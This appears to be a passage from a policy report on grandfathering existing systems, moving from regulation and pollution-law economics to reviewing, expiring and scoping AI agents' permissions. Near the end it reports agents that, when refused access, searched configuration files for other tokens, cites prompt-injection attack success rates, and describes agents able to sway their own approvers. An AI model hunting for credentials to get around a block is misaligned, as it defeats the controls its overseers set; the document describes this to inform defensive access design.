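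Waivers may become more common too. A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including the ban on improper large-scale surveillance. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes CDT's Tom Bowman, who objects that such a waiver has no expiry date or independent review. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's yearly recertification should still apply to waivers of its seven practices, but it doesn't cover waivers of requirements that exist only in the DHS directive.

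### State rules with a later date for existing systems

California's privacy regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also cover private companies. A covered business must assess the risks of certain kinds of data processing before it starts. If the processing was already under way when the rules took effect, the business has until 31 December 2027 to assess it. An employer that has scored job applicants with software since 2024 can therefore continue for almost two years without an assessment, but one that started in February 2026 had to complete the assessment first. Separate duties for automated decisions, such as telling people about them, apply to both old and new systems from 1 January 2027.

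California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model released before the law took effect in January 2026 needs no report unless it is substantially modified. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and developers to report serious incidents. These duties apply to the company, so they can cover its older models as well. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California law closely and seems to treat older models the same way.

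### An order to withdraw two models

A government can also act directly against a deployed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

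The order took away legal permission without changing what the models could technically reach. Anthropic couldn't avoid the order by relabelling a model, as agencies could under M-25-21. But it covered only two models, and it was far more disruptive for their users. Agencies had a year to prepare for the April deadline, whereas a business that relied on either model had to find a substitute or wait 19 days.

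## When exempting what already exists is justified: the theory and the record

Economists and lawyers have studied for decades whether to exempt existing systems from new requirements, mostly with factories and buildings in mind. Their basic rule is to exempt a system if changing it or shutting it down would cost more than the harm this would prevent over the system's remaining life. But an exemption can do more harm than this rule accounts for, because it also affects how people behave.

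### The cost-benefit rule

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, starts with the example of a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law then required. A cheaper and better scrubber is now available, and anyone building a new factory should install it. The owner of the old factory would also have to buy it, and perhaps rebuild part of the plant to fit it, but pollution would fall only by the difference between the two scrubbers. Requiring the new scrubber in old factories can therefore be wasteful even when requiring it in new ones is sensible.

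In Shavell's example, an existing safety device leaves a 7% risk of an accident that would do $700,000 of harm. A better device costs $20,000 and lowers the risk to 5%. Switching prevents 2% of $700,000, or $14,000, in expected harm, so the owner should keep the old device. If the accident would do $900,000 of harm and a $22,000 device would lower the risk to 4%, switching would prevent $27,000 in expected harm and be worth the cost.

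In symbols, let p₀ be the risk with the existing device, p₁ the risk with the new one, h the harm from an accident and C the cost of the new device. The owner should keep the old device if:

C > (p₀ − p₁)h

Shavell then adjusts the cost of switching, which rises if the owner must remove old equipment or halt production and falls if the owner can sell the old device or no longer has to maintain it. If the old device in the first example costs $9,000 to maintain, the net cost of switching falls to $11,000, and the owner should switch after all.

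His model has only one later period, so it doesn't distinguish a system with two years left from one with ten. To account for the remaining time, let B be the expected harm the change prevents each year and T the number of years the system will keep running. The exemption is justified if C > B × T.

Suppose a company has two old agents, each with a login that grants far more access than it needs. Moving either agent to a narrower login means rewriting its database connection, which costs $30,000. The change would cut the yearly risk of a $600,000 accident from 3% to 1%, reducing expected harm by $12,000 a year.

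| | Agent with 2 years left | Agent with 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the change | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| Better choice | Exempt it | Change it |

The break-even point is two and a half years. Discounting future harm would move it slightly later but wouldn't change either choice.

The answer depends on T, and the estimate of T usually comes from the team that wants the exemption. If the first agent is still running after four years, the company has accepted $48,000 of expected harm to save $30,000. The team may also compare the wrong costs, because it pays for the rewrite while customers bear much of the harm from an accident.

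### Which old systems the rule favours

Shavell's argument applies only to durable precautions, such as equipment that keeps reducing risk for years after purchase. It gives no reason to exempt behaviour that people can easily change. A company that has been inspecting its chemical tanks once a week can start inspecting them three times a week as easily as a new company can. Similarly, Shavell knows of no law that exempts people who already drive from a new speed limit.

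Local building rules often follow this distinction. If a town requires houses to stand at least 50 feet from the road, an existing house at 30 feet can usually stay indefinitely. Moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the benefit would be mostly aesthetic. But towns often require owners of existing properties to connect to a new sewer or fence off a hazard, because the work is fairly cheap and protects people.

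The case for an exemption also depends on whether the old system met an earlier standard. Replacing a factory's old scrubber adds only the difference between the old and new ones, while installing one in a factory that has none brings the full benefit. Shavell would exempt the factory without a scrubber only if fitting one to an existing building costs much more than including one in a new design. Many agents resemble that factory because nobody ever reviewed their access, so a first review could remove a large risk.

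### How the prospect of an exemption changes behaviour

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, is more sceptical of exemptions. He argues that the risk that the law will change is much like any other business risk, and that leaving this risk to the market seems more efficient than protecting people from it.

In *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003) explains the reasoning with floods. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits from building there but don't bear the flood losses. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects an exemption if its product turns out to be dangerous will make too much of it now. People who can't bear the risk can buy insurance, and large companies spread the risk among their shareholders.

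The insurance part of the argument is weak. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, notes that insurance against changes in the law is largely unavailable, mainly because one change causes losses for many people at once. He concludes that lawmakers should generally soften such changes. This is a better argument for helping a small business than for helping a large corporation, which spreads its losses across thousands of shareholders.

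Shavell also answers the flood-plain argument. Where the law prescribes a particular scrubber, a factory can't install a worse one in the hope of a later exemption. And if regulators exempt only the factories that would be wasteful to change, the exemption doesn't prevent useful changes. But where the law makes companies pay for all the harm they cause, he accepts Kaplow's objection, since companies will then weigh the costs themselves.

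That answer works less well for agents. Before a company adds a control, its teams often decide for themselves how much access to give an agent. A team that expects existing permissions to be exempt has little reason to set up a login with limited access. If it expects to justify every permission later, it has some reason to ask for fewer now.

Kaplow's conclusion depends on the new rule being a good one. If the rule is a mistake, relief from it limits the damage, and an access control that blocks needed work is partly a mistake. He also thinks that applying 90% of a rule immediately often preserves more than 90% of its net benefit, because the strictest tenth usually adds little, whereas delaying the rule loses all of its benefit for as long as the delay lasts. By the same logic, a company that can't apply a new control in full should revoke the most dangerous permissions immediately rather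 than postpone everything.

### Rushing in before the date and holding on after it

An exemption gives people a reason to act before the cut-off date. In Shavell's analysis, companies enter a harmful business earlier than they otherwise would to gain exempt status, so there is more of the harmful activity than there should be. Nash, a legal scholar, adds that people may also anticipate and adjust to government efforts to prevent this. The EU's AI Act strengthens the incentive by letting one early sale exempt later units of the same system.

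An employee can request a permission in minutes, whereas building a power plant before a cut-off date takes years and a lot of money. If a company announces in January that its new gateway will accept all access that exists on 1 March, its teams will probably request a lot of access in February. The company can prevent this by recording everyone's access before the announcement and using the date of that record as the cut-off.

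After the cut-off, the exemption gives people a reason to keep old systems. Nash and Revesz (2007) explain in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that an exempt plant has an advantage over new plants that must meet the stricter standard, so its owner runs it for longer than if there were no regulation at all. The advantage is greater if the owner can also modernise the plant without losing the exemption.

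This undermines the cost-benefit rule, which treats the system's remaining life as fixed. The agent qualified for an exemption because it had only two years left. If its replacement would need a six-week security review, the team may decide to keep the old agent three years longer than planned. The company would then accept $60,000 of harm, twice the cost of the change.

Lawmakers often respond by ending the exemption when the owner modifies the system. Shavell sees some sense in this because upgrading can cost less during a renovation. If electricians have already opened the walls of an old house, they can bring the wiring up to code for less. But owners may keep their spending just below the level that ends the exemption. In his example, a factory doesn't build a cafeteria its workers would value because the expense would end its exemption from a pollution rule.

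### Fairness to people who relied on the old rule

Even an inefficient exemption might be fair. Hsu (2006) recounts that when Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, one reason for exempting existing facilities was that a sudden change would frustrate their owners' expectations. On this view, governments shouldn't change the rules after people have acted on them. The traditional argument against retroactive laws, as Frisch (2007) sets it out, is that people act to get good results, and a retroactive law defeats their reasonable plans by changing the legal results of what they have already done.

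Kaplow considers the argument from people's expectations circular. People will expect exemptions only if governments normally grant them, so their expectations can't settle whether governments should. He adds that investors know laws change often. Some scholars would protect only those who relied on a long-settled law, but Kaplow doubts that this narrower principle has a clear basis either.

Shavell is more sympathetic to grandfathering, but his argument also rests on costs, because people who relied on a rule may have bought durable equipment that would be wasteful to replace. He rejects the claim that the risk of stricter rules will discourage activity too much. A factory that meets the pollution standard doesn't pay for the pollution it still emits, so there is probably too much activity already.

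Kaplow's objection is less convincing when someone has made a specific promise. If a company signs a contract giving a vendor's agent access to its sales records for two years, the vendor's expectation comes from the contract rather than a guess about future policy. But the vendor has no claim to access after the two years end.

The fairness argument also tends to consider only the owners of old systems. People who live near an exempt power plant may have expected the new law to give them cleaner air. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness can't justify an exemption that lacks significant limits. Owners can fairly ask for notice and time to adjust, which is much less than a permanent exemption.

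### The Clean Air Act and old power plants

The Clean Air Act is the best-studied case. In 1970 Congress set federal emission standards for new power plants but left existing ones to the states. In 1977 it added New Source Review, a programme that in effect required new coal plants to install sulphur dioxide scrubbers. An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner made a major modification.

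*Still your grandfather's boiler*, a working paper by Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), reports that lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years. Yet more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. A scrubber for a medium-sized boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million to install, so owners had a good reason to keep boilers that weren't required to have one. The survival figure alone doesn't prove that the exemption kept old boilers running, since they might have lasted longer than expected without it.

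To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared exempt boilers with boilers that had to meet the federal rules. They adjusted for the boilers' characteristics and for state pollution limits, and used differences in how the federal rules applied to boilers of different sizes and uses. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. The extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage annually.

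These figures imply a yearly retirement rate of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. After 20 years at those rates, 44% of boilers would still be running without the exemption and 72% with it. The study can't rule out every other difference between old and new boilers as a cause, but the estimated effect is large and persisted despite later, stricter policies.

In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled owners' decisions to replace boilers, add scrubbers or buy cleaner coal. He fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt. When he simulated ending the exemption that year, owners replaced about 350 more boilers in the first year, and emissions in 1995 were about 60% lower.

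He also simulated keeping the exemption and making the standard for new boilers 10% stricter. As the theory predicts, owners of exempt boilers replaced fewer of them. But total emissions fell, because most of the boilers they no longer built would have burned coal, which is dirtier than oil or gas. So a stricter rule can reduce emissions even when an exemption delays replacement. The 60% figure calls for some caution, because a model fitted to small changes in behaviour may not accurately predict the effect of such a large policy change.

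*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) examines where plants closed. If the exemption was keeping old plants open, it should have had the most effect where owners would face strict rules wherever they built a replacement. Plants in strictly regulated areas were much less likely to retire if the surrounding areas were also strict. The paper describes this evidence as suggestive.

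Bushnell and Wolfram also studied what happened when the government began enforcing the rule on major modifications. In 1999 it took action against seven utility companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority over work done up to 20 years earlier. They compared plants that could lose their exemption with plants that already had scrubbers, since enforcement was likely to affect the latter little. Capital spending fell more at the plants at risk, but they found no clear effect on running costs or fuel efficiency.

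In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have used less fuel and been more reliable. A regional Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official ruled that this was a major modification. The company eventually agreed to limit the plant's output to its earlier level to avoid having to meet the new-plant standards.

In 2003 the EPA tried to let owners spend up to 20% of a plant's replacement cost without triggering a review, but a court struck down the rule. Shavell criticises the modification test because owners usually lost the exemption only if the work increased pollution. A renovation that left pollution unchanged didn't trigger an upgrade, even when the upgrade would have been cheap to include.

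It is less clear whether Congress should have granted the exemption at all. Revesz and Jack Lienke later argued in a book that the exemption was the law's tragic flaw because it encouraged old plants to keep running, as Oren (2016) recounts in *Struggling for Context*. Shavell thinks some exemption was reasonable because retrofits were expensive, but he objects to the lack of an end date. Old plants cost more to maintain each year while pollution controls improve, so an exemption that was justified at first can become unjustified even if no one modifies the plant.

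### The chemicals accepted in 1976

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 exempted far more at once. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce went onto the EPA's first inventory, and companies could keep making them without showing they were safe. Anyone who wanted to make a chemical not on the list had to notify the EPA 90 days beforehand.

The EPA could still restrict an old chemical, but it had to build the case itself. The US Government Accountability Office (2005), in *Chemical Regulation*, reported that in almost three decades the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. Congress had singled out one of those five, PCBs, in the Act.

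The small number of restrictions shows how hard it was to end an exemption once the regulator bore the burden of proof, but not how many of the chemicals were dangerous, since many may have been harmless. The EPA generally needed evidence of risk or wide exposure before it could order tests, but it often couldn't get that evidence without the tests. In 1989 it banned most products containing asbestos, a well-known cause of cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the EPA hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate measure.

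In 2016 Congress removed the law's "least burdensome" test, told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing old chemicals. The agency had to be conducting at least 20 high-priority reviews by the end of 2019, and it normally has to finish each within three years. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, it banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form still imported.

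The EPA also asked companies which chemicals they had made or imported in the previous ten years. Fewer than half of the roughly 86,000 chemicals then on the inventory were in active use. Companies must notify the agency before they bring back an inactive one. This reduced the backlog with little effort, but at 20 reviews every three years, reviewing 40,000 active chemicals would still take 6,000 years.

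A company with 10,000 unreviewed permissions has a much smaller version of the same problem. It can ask which permissions are still used and drop the rest, but then it has to decide which to review first. It also has to decide whether permissions that nobody gets around to reviewing stay in force, as unreviewed chemicals stayed on the market under the 1976 law.

### Facebook's extra year for existing apps

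Facebook's case concerns technical permissions and is the closest to AI agents. Outside apps on Facebook could often collect data about a user's friends, even if those friends had never used the app. On 30 April 2014, Facebook announced that it would end this access. New apps were denied it immediately, but existing apps could keep it until 30 April 2015.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges in its complaint in *United States v. Facebook* (2019) that Facebook made private arrangements with dozens of developers to let them keep collecting data about users' friends after the exemption was supposed to end. Some of these arrangements lasted until June 2018, more than three years past the deadline.

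The complaint also describes a 2013 audit, which found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. The extra year can't have caused this, because the audit came before it. But Facebook already had evidence of heavy data collection when it chose to let existing apps continue.

The best-known misuse of friends' data overlaps with the extra year. In *How Trump Consultants Exploited the Facebook Data of Millions* (2018), Rosenberg, Confessore and Cadwalladr report that the academic Aleksandr Kogan began harvesting data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, in June 2014. Facebook has said he created his quiz app in 2013, so it would have qualified for the extra year, whereas an app launched in June 2014 wouldn't have received friends' data. This is the scarcity effect Kaplow describes, in which an exemption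 can become more valuable because newcomers can't get the same thing.

In 2014, Facebook let existing apps keep their access to user data without asking developers to justify their need for it. The FTC's complaint covered this exemption, along with misleading privacy settings, facial recognition and the use of phone numbers for advertising. Facebook settled the case for $5 billion without admitting or denying most of the allegations. Under the settlement, it must cut off developers who fail to justify their need for specific user data.

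A year was probably generous for removing a data permission, though some developers had to redesign their products. The private exceptions were harder to defend, because friends who had heard that the access was ending had no way to know about them.

### How far the comparison holds for AI permissions

A permission is usually much easier to remove than a power plant is to rebuild. An administrator can often switch one off in a minute and restore it just as quickly. In Shavell's terms, a permission is more like the frequency of tank inspections than like a scrubber, so the case for a lasting exemption is weak. If nobody needs the permission, removing it does almost no harm, so even a small risk justifies it.

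There may be nobody who knows whether a permission is needed. At the invented company from earlier, 90 days of logs showed no use of 7,041 permissions, but the agents needed 391 of them. A randomly chosen unused permission therefore has a 5.6% chance of being needed. If an average failure costs $1,000, the expected cost of revoking one is about $56. This average is misleading because most failures might take an hour to fix, while a backup restoration blocked during an outage could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

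The company can find some of these hidden dependencies by switching off a permission when use is low, with someone ready to restore it, and seeing what breaks. The owner of a power plant can't install a scrubber temporarily to find out what it would cost. Shavell's regulator often has to rely on average costs and so exempts some plants that could change cheaply. A company that can test permissions one at a time has less justification for a blanket exemption.

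Experiments don't help when the permission is part of something the company can't change. The founder of PocketOS wanted a token that could only manage web domains, but Railway doesn't seem to have offered one. Removing the permission to delete volumes would have meant waiting for Railway to redesign its tokens or moving to another provider. A temporary exemption can be reasonable then, provided the company limits the damage the token could do in the meantime, for example by keeping backups it can't reach.

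In doubtful cases, revoking first is also safer because the company can restore a permission it removed by mistake but can't recall customer records that an agent has already sent to a stranger. The exceptions are permissions for emergencies, where even a short delay can do lasting harm.

The two incentives should apply to AI permissions as well, but we can't infer how strongly from the Clean Air Act studies. Owners kept old boilers partly to avoid scrubbers that cost millions of dollars, while a team that keeps an old agent may only be avoiding a few weeks of review. Agents also go out of date quickly as models improve. An old agent's login is more likely to survive than the agent itself, because a team can connect a new agent to it without requesting new access. An exemption should therefore cover only a particular agent's use of a login, and end when another agent takes over.

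Detroit Edison's turbine blades are a warning about which changes should end an exemption. If every update ends an agent's exemption, its team may put off security fixes. The company could let updates that fix a flaw or reduce access go ahead without a full review. It should still review an agent's permissions when it makes larger changes, such as moving the agent to a new platform, even if the agent doesn't request more access. Microsoft's exemption for old app consents ends only when an app requests new or broader permissions, so other large changes don't lead to a review, much as renovations that left pollution unchanged didn't under the Clean Air Act.

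Fairness to those who relied on the old rule matters less inside a company, because a team has no right to keep its agent's access to the company's own data. Outside vendors have a better claim if the company promised them access and they built products around it. Advance notice and a sunset date would meet most of that claim.

Legal permission is closer to the power-plant case. A vendor whose hiring system is exempt under Article 111 of the AI Act might need months of testing and documentation, and perhaps a redesign, to comply. That can justify an exemption for a few years. But Shavell's reasons for limiting the exemption of power plants apply here too. Old systems become more expensive to maintain, and the benefit of replacing them grows as better ones appear. Both changes probably happen faster with hiring software than with coal boilers, which makes an exemption with no end date harder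 to defend.

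## How grandfathered permissions are reviewed, expire or lapse

A company can end a permission's exemption by reviewing and removing the permission, setting a date for it to expire, requiring new approval when the agent changes, or replacing lasting permissions with new ones for each task. Reviews are the usual method, but reviewers remove very little. An end date works better because access stops unless someone renews it, though this can also interrupt important work.

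### Access reviews

In an access review, someone decides whether the company should keep or remove each existing permission:

1. The company lists its agents, their logins and everything those logins can do, including access that comes through groups and MCP servers.
2. It finds an owner for each permission, ideally someone who knows what the agent is for.
3. The owner decides whether to keep the permission.
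4. An administrator removes the rejected permissions and checks that they no longer work.

A good owner can catch excess permissions that a log wouldn't reveal. If an agent reads the payroll database every night for a report that nobody opens any more, the log shows a permission in regular use, but the owner may know that the report is obsolete.

In practice, owners approve nearly everything. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten specialists estimated, on average, that 22.8% of access in mid-sized and large organisations was excessive. It contrasts this with a real case in which reviewers revoked 1.2%. If both figures held at one company, and every revocation was correct, the review would remove about one excess permission in 19.

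The 22.8% is only an informed guess, but other evidence supports the low removal rate. In *Beyond the Rubber Stamp*, a 2026 KuppingerCole conference talk, a speaker from SailPoint, which sells access-review software, says its typical customer revokes less than 2%. She admits to skimming her own team's list and approving it. SailPoint now promotes an alternative, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but it is also criticising a product it helped to popularise.

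Reviewers often don't know what a permission does, and they have other work to do. If they remove a useful permission, they may hear complaints within hours, while keeping an unneeded one may never cause visible trouble. Requiring them to explain their decisions doesn't necessarily help. One specialist told Baumer and colleagues about a reviewer who filled every required note with question marks.

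Baumer and colleagues also tested whether a preselected answer improves decisions. They gave 102 participants, mostly students with a background in business informatics and IT security, a description of an invented marketing department and 160 permissions to review, half of which were excessive.

| Preselected answer | Average time | Permissions kept | Excess among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
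| Keep | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Revoke | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

Preselecting "revoke" led people to remove more permissions, including more that the department needed, and the remaining list was no cleaner. All three groups removed far more than 1.2%, probably because they had a document explaining each team's work and no colleague would complain about a mistake. Giving real reviewers that kind of information may matter more than redesigning the form.

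People who approve single actions show a similar habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. This figure isn't comparable to an approval rate for reviews of lasting access, because each prompt covers one action, such as running a command, and most of those actions are probably safe.

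To test how often people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't protecting their own systems. Still, someone reviewing hundreds of permissions in an afternoon could easily tire in the same way.

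Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some presumably just want a different design, but people may look harder at a whole plan than at one command. Reviewers of access permissions could therefore ask owners first what each agent is for, then which permissions that job needs.

A low removal rate can also mean either that the existing permissions are appropriate or that reviewers approve everything. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published in 2018 by ISACA, an association for IT auditors, advises companies to consider less frequent reviews when the reviews lead to few changes. That makes sense if the permissions are appropriate. A company can test whether reviewers notice errors by adding some permissions it knows are wrong to the list and counting how many they catch.

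Software can make better use of the few removals that reviewers make. Groll (2025) describes a method that finds permissions similar to those a reviewer has rejected and recommends removing them too. This should suit AI agents, because a company often creates many agents from one template. Most research on fitting such methods into a company's procedures still leaves the final decision to a person.

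Removal can also fail. Okta's *Access Certifications*, the documentation for a common review product, explains that the software automatically removes only access that a user received individually. An administrator has to remove access granted through a group by hand. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that revoking an agent's read access doesn't recall information it has already released.

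### Why checking permissions one by one misses combinations

Even a careful reviewer can approve permissions that are dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives an example with two agents. The first agent requests a document that it may read only after approval, and it can add evidence to the file on that request. The second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to approve the request. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the first agent influence the decision on its own access.

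Least privilege asks what an agent can reach. Parisel proposes also asking what it could bring about through other agents, and calls limiting this "least autonomy". The check works as follows:

1. Arrange the company's resources in a tree, with departments as branches, and label the sensitive ones.
2. Calculate how far apart any two resources are.
3. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Keep the arrow only if their permissions span at least a chosen distance.
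4. Follow the arrows and look for forbidden patterns, such as an agent that can influence its own approver, or a path that joins two areas the company wants to keep apart.

The distance between two resources is:

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources in different finance teams have D = 2 and F = 1.75, which gives a distance of about 0.05. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, D is 1 and the distance is about 0.22, which Parisel uses as the threshold. The requesting agent can write a finance report and the approving agent can read an engineering policy, so the arrow between them stays and the check finds the problem.

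A separate limit covers what one agent can do, either alone or through others. One agent in the example can write audit evidence and read legal records. These are 0.875 apart, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 even though the agent is not connected to any other agent.

People couldn't check combinations of permissions by hand. The invented company's 10,000 permissions form almost 50 million pairs, and its two reviewers would need about a thousand years to check them at five minutes a pair. Parisel's method needs at most about 100 million simple comparisons for 200 agents with 50 permissions each, which is little work for a computer.

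The check finds possible routes but doesn't show that an agent could use them, so it may raise many false alarms. The company also has to choose the thresholds and label its resources, and the check misses any agent that isn't in the inventory. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented company.

Permissions can also add up in quantity. Wei and Xiong note that two agents that are each allowed one purchase will buy two things, even if the task called for one. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined access among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

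### Sunset dates and removal after disuse

If the owner does nothing, a permission stays in force after an ordinary review, but one with a sunset date ends on that date. When the company accepts the permission, it records the sunset date, and it warns the owner as the date approaches. The SailPoint speaker suggests granting access for 90 days as one alternative to the usual practice of granting it indefinitely.

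Sunset dates work well for access that nobody cares about, such as the permissions of an abandoned trial. They work less well if owners can renew a whole list with one click, because the list gets no more attention than it would in a review. The company could require owners to name a current task for each permission they renew. It also needs to put the date on the permission itself, since software can often renew an expired token without anyone's approval.

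Spreading out the expiry dates avoids a rush. If all 10,000 permissions end on day 90, most of the requests will probably arrive in the final week. If their end dates are spread evenly over the 90 days, about 156 come up for review each working day, and the two reviewers can handle those in 13 of their combined 16 hours that day.

A company can also remove any permission that an agent hasn't used for a set period. This avoids reviewer fatigue because nobody has to decide on each permission. But like a list learned from logs, the rule keeps excess permissions that agents use and removes permissions that they need but rarely use.

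Trial revocation reduces the harm from mistakenly revoking a permission that is rarely used but still needed. The company switches the permission off but keeps a record of it. If an agent requests it, the gateway blocks the request and alerts someone who can restore the permission within minutes. The company deletes the record only if nobody has needed the permission by the end of the trial.

Restoring access quickly greatly reduces delays. At the invented company, learning from 90 days of logs would cause about 250 failed tasks in the first year of enforcement. The delays would total about 63 hours if each task waited 15 minutes for someone to restore access, and 2,000 hours if each waited an eight-hour working day.

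The trial also has to last long enough for rare tasks to come up. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a product that lets reviewers restore access they have revoked, but only while the review is open. The SailPoint speaker says that reviews typically take 30 days. A task that comes up at random, once a year on average, has an 8% chance of occurring in that time. A 30-day trial would therefore reveal about 31 of the 391 needed permissions that the logs missed, while a year-long trial would reveal about 247.

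An agent that is refused access may look for a way around the refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and searched settings and configuration files for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and calls in a person. A gateway running a trial revocation could use the same instruction and limits.

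### Change triggers and the model-upgrade problem

A permission may have been reasonable for the agent that first received it but not for what the agent has since become. Change triggers deal with this, and a company can define them more precisely than EU law defines a significant change:

| Change | How the company can notice it | What needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| A tool's definition | The stored fingerprint no longer matches | The agent's use of that tool |
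| The agent's purpose | The owner reports it, or the agent's instructions change | All the agent's permissions |
| The agent's owner | Staff records show that the owner has left or moved | Keeping the agent at all, then its most dangerous permissions |
| The underlying model | The agent's settings name a new model or version | Permissions that could do serious harm |

A change of purpose is the easiest to miss because it can happen gradually. An agent that sorts customer complaints might start drafting replies, then sending them, without anyone calling this a new job.

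Companies may also miss a change of owner. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, and the security company HID surveyed 500 IT and security decision-makers. Although 94% said their organisation could revoke a departing employee's access within 24 hours, 35% had experienced delays or failures in the past two years. The survey covered only employees' access, and an agent's service account is probably easier to overlook because it may not carry the employee's name.

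A new model is a different kind of change because the list of permissions stays the same. Suppose an agent can read a company's source code and run commands in a test environment. With an older model, it summarises the code and runs the tests. A more capable model can use the same two permissions to find a security flaw, write a program that exploits it and keep trying for hours, but whoever approved the access had a weaker system in mind.

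An upgrade can also reduce some risks, for instance if the new model is better at ignoring instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. Trajectory Labs compared models on this by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With the permission checks off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic paid for the tests, and each company's models ran in its own coding agent, so the models may not explain the whole gap. But the results suggest that a company could greatly change its exposure to these attacks by switching models, without changing any permissions.

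In July 2026, an international group of AI safety experts published guidance that recommends confirming an agent's credentials again when its underlying model changes. It also asks model developers to announce important changes, such as new capabilities. The guidance isn't binding, and confirming a credential doesn't involve reassessing whether the agent needs each permission. Parisel's procedure calls for a new check when permissions, resources or approval steps change, so a model upgrade alone wouldn't trigger one.

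Reviewing every permission after each upgrade would take too long. With four upgrades a year, the invented company's two reviewers would spend 3,333 hours on reviews, about 80% of their time. If 400 of the permissions could allow severe and irreversible harm, reviewing only those would take 33 hours per upgrade. The company could test the new model on the agents' usual tasks before release and look for unexpected uses of the remaining permissions.

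### Permissions computed for each task

Reviews, sunset dates and change triggers all leave agents with standing access, which stays in force even when they aren't using it. A company could instead grant permissions for one task at a time, as Microsoft's dynamic permissions are meant to do. The international guidance favours this approach, and says that wider access should require explicit authorisation rather than be inherited from broad permissions assigned at deployment. By that standard, a grandfathered permission is acceptable only as a temporary measure.

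Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can work out what a task needs. The test used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label stating which of 15 permissions it required. Before a task starts, the system applies three checks:

1. A fixed limit for each department rules out permissions that its staff never need.
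2. A small language model reads the task and predicts the permissions it requires.
3. A set of rules removes dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and sending data to a website, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

The agent receives only the permissions that pass all three. Noyan trained the small model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission 1 to 3 points for its risk, so an agent that holds all 15 permissions has 31 points.

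| Checks applied | Exposure removed | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task predictions only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

The rules on dangerous pairs removed nothing more, because the predictions never let a forbidden pair through.

The 84.4% counts every removed permission, including needed ones, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Another of Noyan's measures better reflects the excess that remained. The average task received permissions worth about 4.9 points, of which about 0.5, or 11%, were unnecessary.

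Wrongful denials are the main obstacle. Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a version fit for real use must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks need) of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. A larger commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, denied needed permissions in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. If the invented company's agents ran 1,000 tasks a day and 23% stopped for a missing permission, handling the requests at five minutes each would take 19 hours a day, more time than its reviewers have.

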